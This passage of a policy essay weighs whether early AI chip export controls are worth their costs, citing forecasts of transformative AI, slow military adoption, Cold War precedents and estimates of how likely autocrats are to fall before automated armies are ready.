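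Acting early has drawbacks, and they matter more if the danger is far away. Ding notes that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic now names 2028. A slip of a year or two is a weak objection when AI has advanced as fast as it has this year. Ding's better point is that armies change slowly. Electricity transformed them over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and Ukraine's ground robots also spend most of their time carrying supplies. If automated armies are ten years away, controls imposed today give China ten years to build its own chip industry and free its suppliers from American influence. Brookings similarly considers looser chip controls more defensible if superintelligence is not imminent.

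Even successful export controls may only delay a regime. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and American Action Forum concludes that this delayed their adversaries but did not stop them from getting the technology.

The value of a delay depends on how likely the ruler is to fall in the meantime. If an embargo delays a personalist ruler's automated force by two years, Escribà-Folch and Wright's estimates imply about an 18% chance that he will be gone before it is ready, compared with about 11% for a single-party regime. These figures assume that sanctions continue throughout and that the old risks still apply while he waits. A sanctioning government that knew it had only two years to remove him might also try harder, and so might his own officers if they realised that the machines were meant to replace them.
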